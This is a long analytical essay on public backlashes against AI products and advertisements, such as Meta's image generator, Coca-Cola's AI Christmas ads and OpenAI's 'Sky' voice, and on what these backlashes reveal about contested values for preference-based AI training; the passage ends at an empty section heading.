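# Public backlash against AI products as evidence of contested human values

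## What counts as a backlash and what it could tell developers

A backlash against an AI product is a burst of public objection to the product or its marketing, large enough that news outlets report it and the company has to respond. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that on 7 July 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, launched an image generator that let people make AI pictures of any adult with a public Instagram account unless that person had opted out. Meta withdrew the feature three days later, after users, privacy campaigners and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected, and said in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark".

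Since 2024, people have raised similar objections to AI advertisements, imitations of real voices, and assistants added to familiar software without users asking for them. Some companies backed down within days. These episodes matter beyond public relations because objectors usually appeal to something they value, such as consent, privacy or human effort, while other people see nothing wrong with the same product. A value is contested when people disagree about whether it matters or how to weigh it against other values.

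### Faults, lawsuits and falling trust

Software has a fault when it fails to do what its makers intended, and engineers can fix that without asking anyone what they value. Meta's tool did what Meta had built it to do. ChatGPT also worked as intended in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model and users protested under the tag #Keep4o. According to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of 1,482 posts on X, the protesters presented the old model as a confidant, so their complaint was different from a report of a broken tool.

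People can join a backlash without a legal claim, and they may object precisely because the law allows what the company did. A lawsuit needs a claimant and a law that somebody has arguably broken, and it can run for years without the public noticing. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a fare, the customer took the airline to a tribunal over who should pay for the error. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own behaviour, one of the company defences collected in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026).

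A general decline in trust falls outside the definition of a backlash because it isn't aimed at a particular product or company. Surveys may show it as a slow change in what people say about "AI", but no company has to respond. Some organised protest also falls outside the definition. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* covers the open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments and a hunger strike against Anthropic, both directed at the race to build more powerful systems. It also covers Peculiar, a town in Missouri where residents opposed a data centre rather than an AI product. Under public pressure, the Board of Aldermen removed data centres from the town's permitted land uses in October 2024.

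### From a product to a rule

A complete backlash has five steps: a product violates an expectation, some people object in public, the objection spreads, the company responds, and a rule may change.

Often nobody had written the expectation down. People who post holiday pictures in public expect strangers to look at them, and few would have thought to add that strangers may not feed the pictures to an image generator. How the objection spreads depends partly on what people can do about the product. In Meta's case, Veiga (2026) reported in *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* that many posts included instructions for opting out. Sharing the complaint therefore also helped friends opt out.

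Companies do not always respond by retreating. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled exams, an algorithm set A-level grades for British school leavers. Its defenders called the system robust and dependable, a response that *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* classifies as justifying the algorithm. A company can also withdraw one feature and leave everything else unchanged, as Meta did when it kept its image generator available.

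The rule that results from a backlash may be a default setting, a company policy, a contract, a law or a model specification, which is a developer's written statement of how its AI models should behave. In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. The company announced that it would not renew the contract, then published AI Principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. Even written rules can be temporary, however, and Google dropped that prohibition in February 2025.

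Pesch, Correljé and colleagues (2016), in *Energy justice and controversies*, studied the same movement in disputes over Dutch energy projects. They use the sociologist Michel Callon's word "overflowing" for when people press concerns that the official procedure leaves out through other channels, such as the media or new action groups. When this outside pressure leads officials to change the procedure itself, they call it "backflowing". Overflowing does not always lead to backflowing, and much of the interest in AI backlashes is in how often it does.

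### Why developers might want the evidence

Developers train AI models to follow human preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers pool these judgments to train a second model, called the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They then train the AI model to produce answers that score highly. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes this process and questions its use of one pooled score.

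Developers commonly train reward models on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If ratings are pooled and 70 raters in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting d is about 0.85, and training pushes the model towards A for everybody. The value of d is the same whether the 30 who preferred B found A slightly worse or found it outrageous.

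Besides strength of feeling, a comparison leaves out the rater's reason, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out. It also gives the rater no way to separate a personal taste from a view about the public good, or to express a preference that neither answer raised. As for the outvoted 30, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) warns that averaging preferences into one reward model favours majorities and in extreme cases disregards minority preferences altogether.

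Carelessness surely explains some of the disagreement among raters, but *Hidden Consensus* draws on research in which disagreement also reflects ambiguous language and real differences in values. This research includes PRISM, a study of 1,500 participants in 75 countries, which found that preferences about AI behaviour are subjective and depend on context. Researchers have proposed training methods that keep the preferences of different groups separate. As of June 2026, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, developers had not applied these methods to broadly available models.

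Surveys fill some of the gaps because researchers can ask people why they hold a view and how strongly, and can reach people who would never rate chatbot answers. But a survey covers only the questions its designers thought to ask. In a backlash the public chooses the subject, so a backlash may reveal unprompted preferences that both comparisons and surveys miss, although nobody controls who takes part.

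### Complaining and leaving

People's stated preferences are what they say they want in surveys, posts or complaints, while their revealed preferences are what their choices suggest they want, whether they use a product, pay for it or give it up. The two often diverge, and choices are not always the better guide. A person can denounce a feature and keep using the app because all their friends are there. Leaving Meta's default switched on revealed very little about what someone wanted, because Meta did not notify people when others made pictures of them.

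In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how people respond when a firm or organisation lets them down. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a member resigns. Voice means complaining, to the managers or to anyone who will listen. Exit costs the firm money, so managers notice it, but they cannot tell from falling sales what they did wrong. People who complain can say why they are unhappy, but complaining takes effort, and managers can ignore it for as long as the complainers keep paying.

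Hirschman saw that leaving and complaining interfere with each other. When leaving is easy, the customers who care most about quality may go first, and the firm loses the people who would have told it what to fix. Customers who find it hard to leave can only complain. Loyalty matters because it keeps some people from leaving and gives them a reason to try to improve things from inside.

The #Keep4o protest is an example of users speaking out (voice) when leaving (exit) would gain them little. OpenAI had removed the choice of model in ChatGPT, and cancelling a subscription would not bring GPT-4o back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* identifies this removal of choice as a key mechanism that turned individual grievances into a collective protest framed in terms of rights.

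Online platforms also blur Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) examines how people talk about "AI slop", a dismissive name for low-quality AI-generated content. Some posters urged others to use the feedback function, which is voice. Others described leaving a video midway when an intrusive AI image came up. This is a small act of exit, but a recommendation algorithm may count it and show the video to fewer people, so leaving has some of the effect of a complaint without giving a reason.

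### Controversy as informal assessment

Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, argued in 1986 that public controversies partly serve as technology assessment, the formal study of what a new technology is likely to do to society. *The value of social conflicts* (Cuppen, 2018) quotes him as writing that "it is possible to profit from controversies". Promoters and opponents of a project produce partly conflicting assessments of it, which they spell out and firm up as they argue. This might bring out effects and interests that planners missed, because a company has little incentive to look for an effect that would ruin its own product, while the people who would suffer the effect have a strong one.

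A plan to store carbon dioxide under Barendrecht, a Dutch town near Rotterdam, illustrates the process. In November 2008 the Dutch government awarded Shell 30 million euros to pump the gas from its refinery into empty gas fields beneath the town. As Pesch and colleagues recount, the official assessment concentrated on local safety, and the project's promoters stressed at public meetings that the scheme was "completely safe". Residents wanted to know why their town should carry the risk and how the project would affect house prices. They also resented being treated as recipients of the technology in the decision process. Assurances about safety could not settle these concerns, just as Meta's early defence that its tool blocked violent and sexual images could not settle a complaint about consent. The minister cancelled the project in November 2010 for "lack of support", and a few months later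 the country abandoned onshore carbon storage.

Shell's narrow approach at Barendrecht has parallels elsewhere. *Ethics and impact assessments of large energy projects* argues that experts who rely on environmental impact assessment, cost-benefit analysis or risk assessment mostly safeguard a single value, such as sustainability, utility or safety.

Cuppen welcomes consultation but doubts that consulting people earlier and better can replace conflict, because the organizers have already limited what will be discussed and some positions form only when a specific project puts something at stake. Cuppen gives the example of a wind park in the northern province of Groningen, whose opponents argued that the province had been a place of extraction for decades, first for peat, then for gas, and now for wind. A standard questionnaire about wind turbines would probably miss that objection.

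It is less clear how far Rip's argument applies to AI products. The Dutch disputes lasted for years, long enough for people to answer each other's claims, whereas an outcry that ends in three days may be over before anyone has tested what the objectors said. The participants differ too. In *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) consulted experts in the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Canada about AI controversies between 2012 and 2022. They found a shift from "deep" disputes, over particular uses such as image recognition, to "wide" ones over generative AI, which cover many subjects in little depth. Deep disputes tend to involve organised communities with demonstrable stakes, which is why Poletti and colleagues consider them more useful for democratic governance. A backlash against one AI feature can have elements of both, because it can include actors who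 fear how their faces will be used and strangers who share the actors' posts but may have no definite stake themselves.

### Three inferences from an outcry

A developer who hears a public outcry might conclude that a value exists, that many people hold it, or that the company should act on it. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, though people easily move from one to the next without it.

Showing that a value exists requires only showing that some people sincerely hold it, but the evidence has to concern their reasons. Anger at an AI advertisement might express respect for human effort, fear for jobs, dislike of the brand or irritation at an ugly picture. Counting angry posts does not distinguish between these reasons. Researchers can read what the objectors wrote, or run experiments that change one feature of the product at a time and see whether the objection disappears. They also have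 to consider whether the anger is really about something other than the product. *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* interprets public engagement with AI, as it appears in the media, as a displaced form of political antagonism more than a dispute about technology. Some of the comments in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* give this interpretation some support. For example, it would be hard to derive a design principle from the comment "Mark Zuckerberg is AI slop".

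Judging how widely people hold a value requires evidence about everyone, including those who said nothing. SAG-AFTRA called Meta's opt-out default "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment" in a statement quoted by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. The union may have been right about the public, but it represents performers, who earn their living with their faces and voices. If people who speak up differ from those who stay silent, there is a selection effect, and collecting more posts from the same sort of people does not remove it. Surveys of representative samples provide better evidence, as do records of what people do once they know about a feature and have a workable way to refuse it.

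Those two facts don't settle what the company should do. A majority may be content with a product that wrongs a few people, and a person's claim over their own face does not obviously weaken because most others are relaxed about theirs. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should be aligned to, goes further and argues that even coherent preferences that are legitimate where people hold them often lead to bad outcomes for society. It proposes a minimum set of non-negotiable objectives, which would rule out many preferences people actually have. Who should set those objectives is at least as contested as the preferences they would exclude, but one can doubt this remedy and still accept the paper's objection to relying on preferences. Deciding whether to adopt an opt-in rule, under which a company must get a person's agreement before using their likeness, requires evidence about whom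 the feature harms and how much use would continue under the rule. It also requires an argument about whether control over one's own face should outweigh other people's freedom to make pictures with it.

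## Advertisements: human effort and sincerity

Advertisements have met some of the fastest and loudest backlashes, although nobody has to use an advertisement and watching one takes about a minute. People make two different complaints about them. The first is about how an advertisement for technology depicts life with that technology. Viewers who hated Google's idea of a fan letter, for example, may not care how Google filmed it. The second is about how an advertisement was made. Viewers may dislike a company's use of generative AI to advertise a soft drink, for example, even if they don't object to the drink itself.

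### Selling technology: "Crush" and "Dear Sydney"

On 7 May 2024 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, posted a film called "Crush" on X to launch a new iPad Pro. For about a minute a hydraulic press flattens musical instruments, paints, books, sculptures and an arcade cabinet, then lifts to reveal the tablet. According to Techopedia, Apple meant to show that one very thin device could handle many kinds of creative work. In his post, Cook called the iPad "the thinnest product we've ever created" and invited people to imagine what they might make with it (Fortune, 2024).

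Many viewers saw only the destruction. One complained of "a thousand beautiful things being destroyed", and others disliked the symbolism of crushing creative tools. MacStories' *Apple Apologizes for Crush! Video* listed the actor Hugh Grant and the director Reed Morano among the critics. Within hours the story had spread well beyond the technology press. Two days after the launch, Apple's vice president of marketing, Tor Myhren, apologised in the trade publication Ad Age, saying Apple had "missed the mark". Meta used the same phrase about its image generator two years later. Apple also scrapped plans to show the film on television, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple apologizes for controversial iPad Pro ad, scraps plans for TV campaign*, but left it online.

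"Crush" does not mention AI, and Cook's post was about thinness, but some people took the film to be about AI. Boing Boing (2024) found it all the more alarming because technology companies were spending so heavily on AI that could take over artists' work. The connection is understandable, since a technology company was showing artists' tools being squashed into a gadget when artists already feared for their work. The reaction is evidence that viewers were already worried about AI, but not of what they think of any particular use of it, because Apple hadn't shown them one. Plenty of people would mind seeing a piano crushed without thinking of AI at all. "Crush" is therefore better evidence that people respect the tools of a craft than that they object to AI, and anyone who counts it as an AI backlash should at least acknowledge this.

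Google's "Dear Sydney", which ran during broadcasts of the Paris Olympics that summer, did advertise an AI product. In the ad, a father explains that his daughter is a devoted fan of the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone and wants to write to her. In the script quoted in TVLine's *Google Pulls Controversial 'Dear Sydney' TV Spot*, he says he is "pretty good with words", but "this has to be just right". He asks Gemini, Google's chatbot, to help his daughter tell McLaughlin-Levrone how inspiring she is, and to mention that the girl plans to break the athlete's world record one day.

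Axios' *Google yanks Olympics ad about AI-drafted fan letter* (2024) reports that critics thought the ad sucked the life out of an old tradition of fandom and showed lazy parenting. In an AFP report carried by The News International, other viewers said it encouraged parents to have their children rely on AI when the children should be learning to express themselves. These objections concern different people. The athlete gets a letter that tells her less about the child, the child misses some practice at putting feelings into words, and the father misses time helping his daughter write.

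MediaPost's *Google Pulls Gemini AI Spot From Olympics* reported Google's reply that Gemini could provide "a starting point, thought starter, or early draft". People write fan letters partly to show that they took some trouble, and a clumsy page in a child's own spelling does this better than a polished one that took seconds. Google's answer is fair only if the quality of the finished letter is all that matters. The script of "Dear Sydney" also weakened Google's case, because the father says he is good with words and so doesn't need a chatbot. A parent who struggled with written English would have been much harder to criticise, and some people who disliked the ad would presumably have sympathised.

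Fortune (2024) reported that Google took "Dear Sydney" out of its television rotation a week after the first broadcast. Google left the film on YouTube with the comments turned off. In explaining the decision, it said the advertisement had "tested well before airing", a remark Gizmodo put in its headline. Google's statement gave no details of the test, so one can only guess why it failed to predict the reaction. The panel may have consisted of people who wouldn't have complained anyway. Or people in a test may judge only whether a film is touching, whereas viewers online also read one another's objections, including some they hadn't thought of.

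### Coca-Cola's Christmas lorries

Coca-Cola's experience showed the same gap between tests and public comment on a larger scale, and is much better documented. Since 1995 the company has run "Holidays Are Coming", an advert showing a convoy of red lorries driving through snow, at Christmas. In November 2024 it released AI-generated remakes. Three AI studios, Secret Level, Silverside AI and Wild Card, each produced a version, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated 'Holidays Are Coming' Coca-Cola ad looks festive but feels artificial*. Javier Meza, Coca-Cola's marketing chief in Europe, said the brief was to update the old film, and AI came up as a way to do it. He added that consumers who saw the new version before its release "loved" it, according to TechRadar's *Coca-Cola’s iconic 'Holidays Are Coming' ad*.

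The YouTube comments were mostly hostile. In one of the most popular, quoted in MediaPost's *Not Everyone Hated That AI-Generated Coca-Cola Holiday Ad*, a viewer called the film "the most soulless commercial possible". Coca-Cola later hid the comments. Artists and advertising professionals complained about wheels that did not turn and people with unsettling, plastic-looking faces, according to Newser's *Coca-Cola Doubles Down on AI Holiday Ads* (2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

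The faults in the wheels and faces could be fixed, so Coca-Cola's second attempt gives a rough idea of how much they had mattered. The company hired Secret Level and Silverside AI again for 2025. The wheels now turned, and animals replaced most of the awkward humans. Mondal (2025), in *AI is a force multiplier, says Coca-Cola’s Pratik Thakar amid holiday-ad backlash*, reported that five specialists refined 70,000 clips in 30 days for one of the films. Pratik Thakar, the company's head of generative AI, called the craftsmanship "ten times better".

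People still complained. The founder of a Kenyan media company wrote on LinkedIn that the film was "even worse than last year" and that technology could copy visuals but not feeling, according to The Grocer (2025). This suggests that better technique would not satisfy everybody, though the comparison between the two years' films is imperfect because some viewers still saw faults. In John (2025), *Everybody's talking about the controversial Coca-Cola Christmas ad*, a design editor complained that the lorry had a different shape in every frame.

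Other people objected to the mismatch between the advertisement's message and the way it was made. Daily Dot collected several of these posts. One said Christmas is about giving and gathering, and accused Coca-Cola of bragging about "how many people you didn't gather & give to". Another described a corporation that had spent a century associating itself with human connection and was now boasting of not using humans. Better animation would not answer this complaint. The complaint would also be weaker against a car insurance advertisement, so the Coca-Cola case may not generalize to other AI films.

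Coca-Cola defended itself in *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season, Embraces AI-Powered Storytelling* (2025), in which Thakar said that real musicians had performed the soundtrack, that people would always lead the creative work, and that AI was a "human enabler". Islam ElDessouky, who is in charge of creative strategy, dismissed the criticism as "noise" in an interview with Food Dive, called the film one of the company's best-tested advertisements ever, and promised to "keep going at it".

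### Three counts of the same outcry

Coca-Cola could also point to support on social media. Sprout Social, which sells social media analysis tools, counted 38,752 posts about the 2025 advertisement and more than 735,000 engagements, such as likes and shares. It rated 61 per cent of the sentiment positive. The Christmas film from the British department store John Lewis came second, with some 13,000 posts and 181,361 engagements, according to Decision Marketing's *Coke AI ad triggers mass debate but most still love it* (2025).

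Marketing-Interactive's *Coca-Cola's 2025 AI-driven holiday ad draws mixed reactions* (2025) gives very different figures from two other firms. CARMA, a media intelligence company, found that 10.2 per cent of conversations since the launch were positive and 32 per cent negative, compared with 23.8 and 31.4 per cent before it. The negative share barely changed, but the positive share fell by more than half. Truescope, another monitoring firm, classed 93.8 per cent of the discussion as neutral and only 1.5 per cent as negative. Most of the rest was either mixed or came from people who suspected that Coca-Cola had started the row on purpose. These four categories add up to 99.9 per cent, so almost none of the discussion could have been classed as positive.

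Even if Sprout Social left out neutral posts, that would not explain the gap between these figures, because CARMA's positive share rises only to about 24 per cent when its neutral conversations are left out too. The firms probably collected different posts over different periods and sorted them by different rules. Sorting these posts is hard. John reproduced a post that praised an old Coca-Cola advertisement for its "personality, warmth and heart" in order to condemn the new one, and a program that looks for friendly words could easily count it as praise for the new one. Sprout Social's 61 per cent is therefore poor evidence that most people liked the film. A small minority could have written all the hostile comments, so they are equally poor evidence that most people hated it.

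### What the audience tests measured

System1 tests advertisements by showing them to a panel of viewers and recording their emotional responses. It gives each advertisement a star rating, which is meant to predict how much it will help the brand grow. The 2024 remake scored 5.9 stars, and the most common responses were "excited" and "uplifted". Only 3 per cent of viewers reacted with contempt, the one negative emotion in the results. MediaPost, which reported the test, quoted a panel member who thought the advertisement looked as if AI had generated it.

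System1 had not told these viewers that AI was involved. Andrew Tindall, a senior vice president at the company, told MediaPost that they saw it as "just another Coca-Cola ad". None of them complained about Santa's fingers or lorries that seemed to glide on ice. Tindall contrasted this with Google's Olympics film, which had presented AI as the attraction, and suggested that brands might avoid trouble by using AI quietly.

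The 2025 film also scored 5.9, which System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* describes as the highest rating its model can give. A few viewers criticised the use of AI, but most talked about the animals and Christmas, and viewers were happiest when the lorries appeared. System1 concluded that AI did not harm ordinary viewers' enjoyment at all. System1 does not state whether it told the 2025 panel how Coca-Cola had made the film. Another testing firm's report, Zappi's *Emotional Ads, Classic Characters and AI* (2025), placed the film among the year's best-performing Christmas advertisements.

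Critics of AI advertising should take these results seriously, because the panel was not made up of people who had come to complain. If the remake had been as repellent as the angriest comments suggested, unsuspecting viewers should have noticed something wrong, and very few did. The visible faults evidently bothered professionals far more than they bothered the audience. The results are enough for a company that only wants to know whether its film will put people in a good mood.

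Some of that good mood, however, comes from the 1995 original. "Holidays Are Coming" also scored 5.9 when System1 tested it in 2023, and the remake had the same lorries and general look. MediaPost reported a suggestion that some viewers may not have realised they were watching a new film. Nostalgia did well generally in 2025, which Opinium's *2025 Christmas Ad Tracker Report* (2025), based on 8,000 British adults, described as a year of reruns and revivals. The test cannot show how people would respond to an unfamiliar AI film from an unfamiliar brand. It also cannot show which of the three Coca-Cola films people liked best, because all three scored at the top of the scale. If Thakar was right that the second remake was ten times better made than the first, the score could not have risen to reflect the improvement.

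A more serious limitation is that people who don't know how a film was made can't object to the method. Suppose a restaurant serves vegetarians a soup made with beef stock and they all praise it. The chef can conclude that the soup tastes good, but can't conclude that the guests don't mind eating beef. The 2024 test has the same problem. To find out whether the method matters to people, researchers would have to show the same film to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one of them about the AI, as experiments on disclosure do.

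Forrester's *Coca-Cola’s AI-Generated Holiday Ads Approach A Creative Tipping Point* drew almost the opposite lesson from System1's. Forrester accepted that keeping quiet about AI could make a commercial more effective, but urged brands to disclose it anyway. It also warned that few brands could rely on a century of Christmas goodwill, as Coca-Cola could. Part of this disagreement is about honesty. Keeping quiet does viewers no harm if they care only about the film, but if they care about how it was made, a brand that conceals the AI gets a high score by withholding what they would have objected to. Coca-Cola took a middle course in 2024 by mentioning "Real Magic AI" in a small, easily missed line of text that appeared for a few seconds near the beginning of the commercial.

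### Why there are people in "Enjoy Joy"

In November 2026 Coca-Cola launched its American Christmas campaign with "Enjoy Joy", a live-action film of families and friends celebrating together, with one version for the general market and another for Hispanic audiences. The trade press interpreted the film as a retreat from AI-generated advertising. Kelly (2026), in *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*, presented it as a change that followed the backlash. Crawford (2026), in *Coca-Cola, Hershey tap holiday nostalgia amid AI backlash*, called it a notable change of direction and linked it to growing weariness with AI content. In Spain, Reason Why's *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026) went further, stating that the company had done without AI after the public's lukewarm response.

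Coca-Cola has given no such reason. *It's Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026), the company's press release announcing the campaign, does not mention AI or any criticism. In it, Stacy Jackson, a vice president in the North American business, talks about looking for fresh ways to join in the holidays while "staying true to what people have always loved" about Coca-Cola. ElDessouky said much the same in 2025 while promoting the AI films, so Jackson's remark is not clearly an admission.

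The trade press may well be right. The change came after two years of complaints, and companies seldom announce that their critics have persuaded them. But other explanations also fit the facts. The tests had gone well, so Coca-Cola may have stopped only because a third remake would have bored people. Ogilvy had also replaced VML as the lead agency. And the contrast with 2025 is smaller than the headlines make it look, since that year's campaign already included "A Holiday Memory", a conventional film about a mother preparing for Christmas. In 2026, Coca-Cola dropped the AI remake that had run beside it.

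Coca-Cola had not given up AI advertising altogether, either. In October 2026, a month before "Enjoy Joy", its Fanta brand released an AI-generated Halloween advertisement. *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show* (Foley, 2026) suggested it might be even worse than the Christmas one. The Fanta advertisement would be hard to explain if the company had accepted the case against AI films on principle. Coca-Cola may have decided instead that Christmas, with its emphasis on family and tradition, is a bad time to use them.

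### A cynical Christmas at McDonald's

On 6 December 2025, McDonald's Netherlands released "It's the Most Terrible Time of the Year", a 45-second film that its agency, TBWA\Neboko, and the production company The Sweetshop had made largely with generative AI. The film shows people struggling with presents, burnt dinners and irritating relatives, and a Christmas tree sending a man through a window, all set to a rewritten version of a well-known Christmas song. A choir then advises everyone to hide in McDonald's until January. The response was overwhelmingly negative, and McDonald's withdrew the film within four days.

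Viewers disliked both the use of AI and the message that Christmas is miserable. McDonald's responded to the complaint about the message, explaining that it had wanted to show the stressful side of the season and acknowledging that for many customers this was "the most wonderful time of the year". The Sweetshop addressed the criticism of AI, stressing that ten people had worked on the film for seven weeks and that it had taken more effort than a conventional production.

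Separating the complaint about AI from the complaint about cynicism would take four films, one warm and one cynical, each in an AI version and a live-action version. Coca-Cola's film is roughly the warm AI version, and it stayed on the air despite the attacks on it. McDonald's Dutch film is the cynical AI version, and it lasted less than a week. This comparison doesn't establish that cynicism made the difference, because the companies also differ in their brands, their main markets and probably their patience, and nobody made a live-action version of the McDonald's film. The two complaints may also have strengthened each other. A sour joke about family gatherings can be affectionate when it comes from people who have evidently been to some, and viewers may be less willing to accept it from a film they think a machine made.

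### Asking people directly in Finland

System1's 2024 panel did not know about the AI, but respondents to a Finnish survey in 2025 and 2026 answered questions that mentioned it. LM Someco, a marketing agency, and Iro Research commissioned the survey, and Markkinointiuutiset's *Kysely* reported the results in September 2026. In 2025, 50.5 per cent of respondents had a negative view of using AI to make an advertising film. In August 2026, 58.8 per cent had a negative view of using AI in advertising. Only 8 per cent were positive, almost the same as the year before, leaving about a third who took neither side.

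The rise of 8.3 percentage points is weaker evidence than it looks. "Advertising" covers much more than films, including AI-written text and fake photographs of products, so some people could have answered differently without changing their minds. The second round also coincided with a local controversy over AI-assisted advertisements featuring Einstein for the supermarket chain S-market. These had annoyed many Finns in August 2026, and some respondents may have had them in mind. The level of disapproval is stronger evidence than the rise. In both years at least half the respondents were negative, and people under 35 were on average more critical than older people, so the disapproval is not just older people's dislike of new technology.

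The survey also asked respondents with a negative view for their reasons. Of these, 74 per cent said that AI made a cheap and low-quality impression, 65 per cent that it made them suspicious of the product, 56 per cent that it made them suspicious of the company, and 42 per cent that it made them feel cheated. Among all respondents, including those who were neutral or positive, about 44 per cent cited the cheap and low-quality impression and about 25 per cent felt cheated.

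The Finnish figures and System1's do not contradict each other. A Finn might tell an interviewer that AI advertising looks cheap and then enjoy an AI film about owls and lorries without suspecting that it was AI-generated. In the interview, people state a preference about a whole category, probably with the worst examples they have seen in mind. System1 records how people feel during one expensive film from a brand they already like. Neither shows what people would do, such as buying something else, after learning that an advertisement they had enjoyed was AI-generated. Some of Coca-Cola's critics did express support for rivals such as Pepsi, as Marketing-Interactive reported, but people can easily praise a rival online without buying its products.

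### Whose effort, and does it matter?

The Finnish respondents mostly gave reasons related to quality and trust. People commenting on the Coca-Cola and "Dear Sydney" ads also brought up human effort, sincerity and artists' livelihoods. These values overlap, but a company could satisfy one and still violate another.

Effort is the most puzzling of these values, because The Sweetshop could point to seven weeks of work and Coca-Cola to its specialists' 70,000 clips, yet there is little sign that either fact softened the criticism. Perhaps the critics did not believe the companies. They may also value effort for what it goes into. An animator who spends a day on one facial expression decides how the face should look, while a day spent rejecting generated clips mostly goes into ruling options out. Thakar, who claimed in the 2025 press release that the AI tools had let the team control "every cinematic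 detail", would dispute this. Viewers also could not see the effort, since they had only the finished film to go by.

Some brands have started to use visible human effort as a selling point. In November 2026, the jeans maker Levi's launched a Christmas campaign in claymation, for which animators move clay figures by hand between frames. *Levi's claymation holiday campaign celebrates handmade craft amid AI bloat* (Karlovitch, 2026) presented it as a celebration of craft. Levi's also had its own reasons to try something new, since its chief executive had said the previous campaign failed to bring in the expected demand. The claymation campaign shows that Levi's thinks people will reward handmade work, but only sales figures could show whether they do.

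Sincerity matters when a message is supposed to come from somebody. Nearly everyone would accept that a fan letter should express what the fan feels, but it's less obvious that a soft-drink advertisement was ever sincere. A paid professional crew filmed Coca-Cola's 1995 lorries to sell Coca-Cola, so a defender of the remakes could fairly ask what AI had taken away. The critics' best answer is probably that people who work on a film can put their own feelings into it even when the client's motives are commercial, and that audiences had come to love this advertisement as part of Christmas. That would also explain why people reacted so strongly to the remakes.

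The concern for livelihoods does not depend on whether people like the film. An illustrator who loses work to an image generator has lost it whether the result is good or bad, and a perfect AI advertisement would be a bigger threat than a bad one. Audience tests therefore don't address this concern, since viewers can love a film that put an animator out of work. Some of Coca-Cola's critics raised the concern when they questioned its decision to do without traditional artists. A video editor quoted in The Grocer wasn't much worried about jobs because AI films of this kind only made brands look cheap, but that reassurance weakens as the films improve.

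Companies set cost, speed and the appeal of trying something new against these values. Coca-Cola said that AI let its teams quickly make versions of a film for different countries and audiences, and it was proud of having put the first entirely AI-generated film on broadcast television. It also argued that most viewers don't care how an advertisement is made. "They just look at the story that they're receiving," ElDessouky said of the mass audience, and System1's panels support that claim. Not caring is reasonable, but one person's indifference carries less weight than another's strong objection. If nine in ten viewers would be equally happy with a filmed version, their contentment is no reason to prefer the AI one, and the case for it has to rest on the money and time it saves.

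## Voices and faces: consent to being imitated

When an AI product imitates someone's face or voice, that person has a more direct complaint than people who dislike an AI advertisement, who are judging somebody else's work. People who are imitated usually ask companies to get their consent. Since 2024, companies and the people they imitated have disagreed about whether silence counts as consent and how close an imitation has to be before a company needs to ask. They have disagreed even though consent seems simpler than sincerity or effort, because a company can ask and the person can answer.

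### OpenAI's "Sky" voice

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that could hold a fluent spoken conversation. Many people who heard the demonstration thought its voice, called Sky, sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" online.

Johansson then said that Altman had invited her to voice ChatGPT in September 2023 and told her that her voice "would be comforting to people", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. She declined. Two days before the demonstration he contacted her agent again, and OpenAI went ahead with it before they had spoken. She said her closest friends could not tell Sky from her, and her lawyers wrote OpenAI two letters asking exactly how it had made the voice. OpenAI stopped using Sky on 19 May.

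OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives the company's own chronology. A casting call on 10 May 2023 drew more than 400 submissions. Casting directors cut these to 14 and then to a smaller group, from which an OpenAI team picked the final five. The actors recorded their voices in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice on 11 September, and she declined a week later. OpenAI released Sky and the other four voices on 25 September. Altman said that OpenAI had never intended Sky to resemble Johansson, and apologised to her for not communicating better.

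A Washington Post investigation, carried in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, supports most of this. The agent of the actress who recorded Sky told the Post that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to her client. The actress's natural voice sounded identical to Sky in brief recordings of her first voice test. This is good evidence that OpenAI neither cloned Johansson's voice nor hired a mimic. OpenAI had also recorded Sky before it asked Johansson, so it didn't order a substitute after she refused. The records are less informative about why OpenAI's team liked that actress, since they could have noticed a resemblance without mentioning it to her.

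If OpenAI copied no recording, the best basis for Johansson's complaint is that listeners associated Sky with her. Altman had wanted her because listeners knew her and might feel at ease with her. A voice that listeners take for hers gives OpenAI some of that benefit without her agreement, even if OpenAI never meant to imitate her, and Altman's one-word post encouraged the association. The Washington Post had described Sky as "somewhat similar" to Johansson at its release, yet OpenAI kept the voice in ChatGPT for almost eight months. The scandal came only after the post and the news of her refusal. This suggests people objected at least partly to how OpenAI had presented Sky, though GPT-4o also spoke more naturally than the earlier system and may have sounded more like her.

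Not everyone thought Sky sounded like Johansson. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI reveals details about ChatGPT voices along with special reference to Sky*, one user wrote that they had never made the connection until somebody told them to, and couldn't have picked Johansson's voice "out of a lineup". OpenAI had promised to pay its voice actors for as long as it used their voices, so when it took Sky down out of respect for Johansson, the actress who recorded Sky may have lost money for work she had agreed to do.

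### Sora 2's rules for characters, the living and the dead

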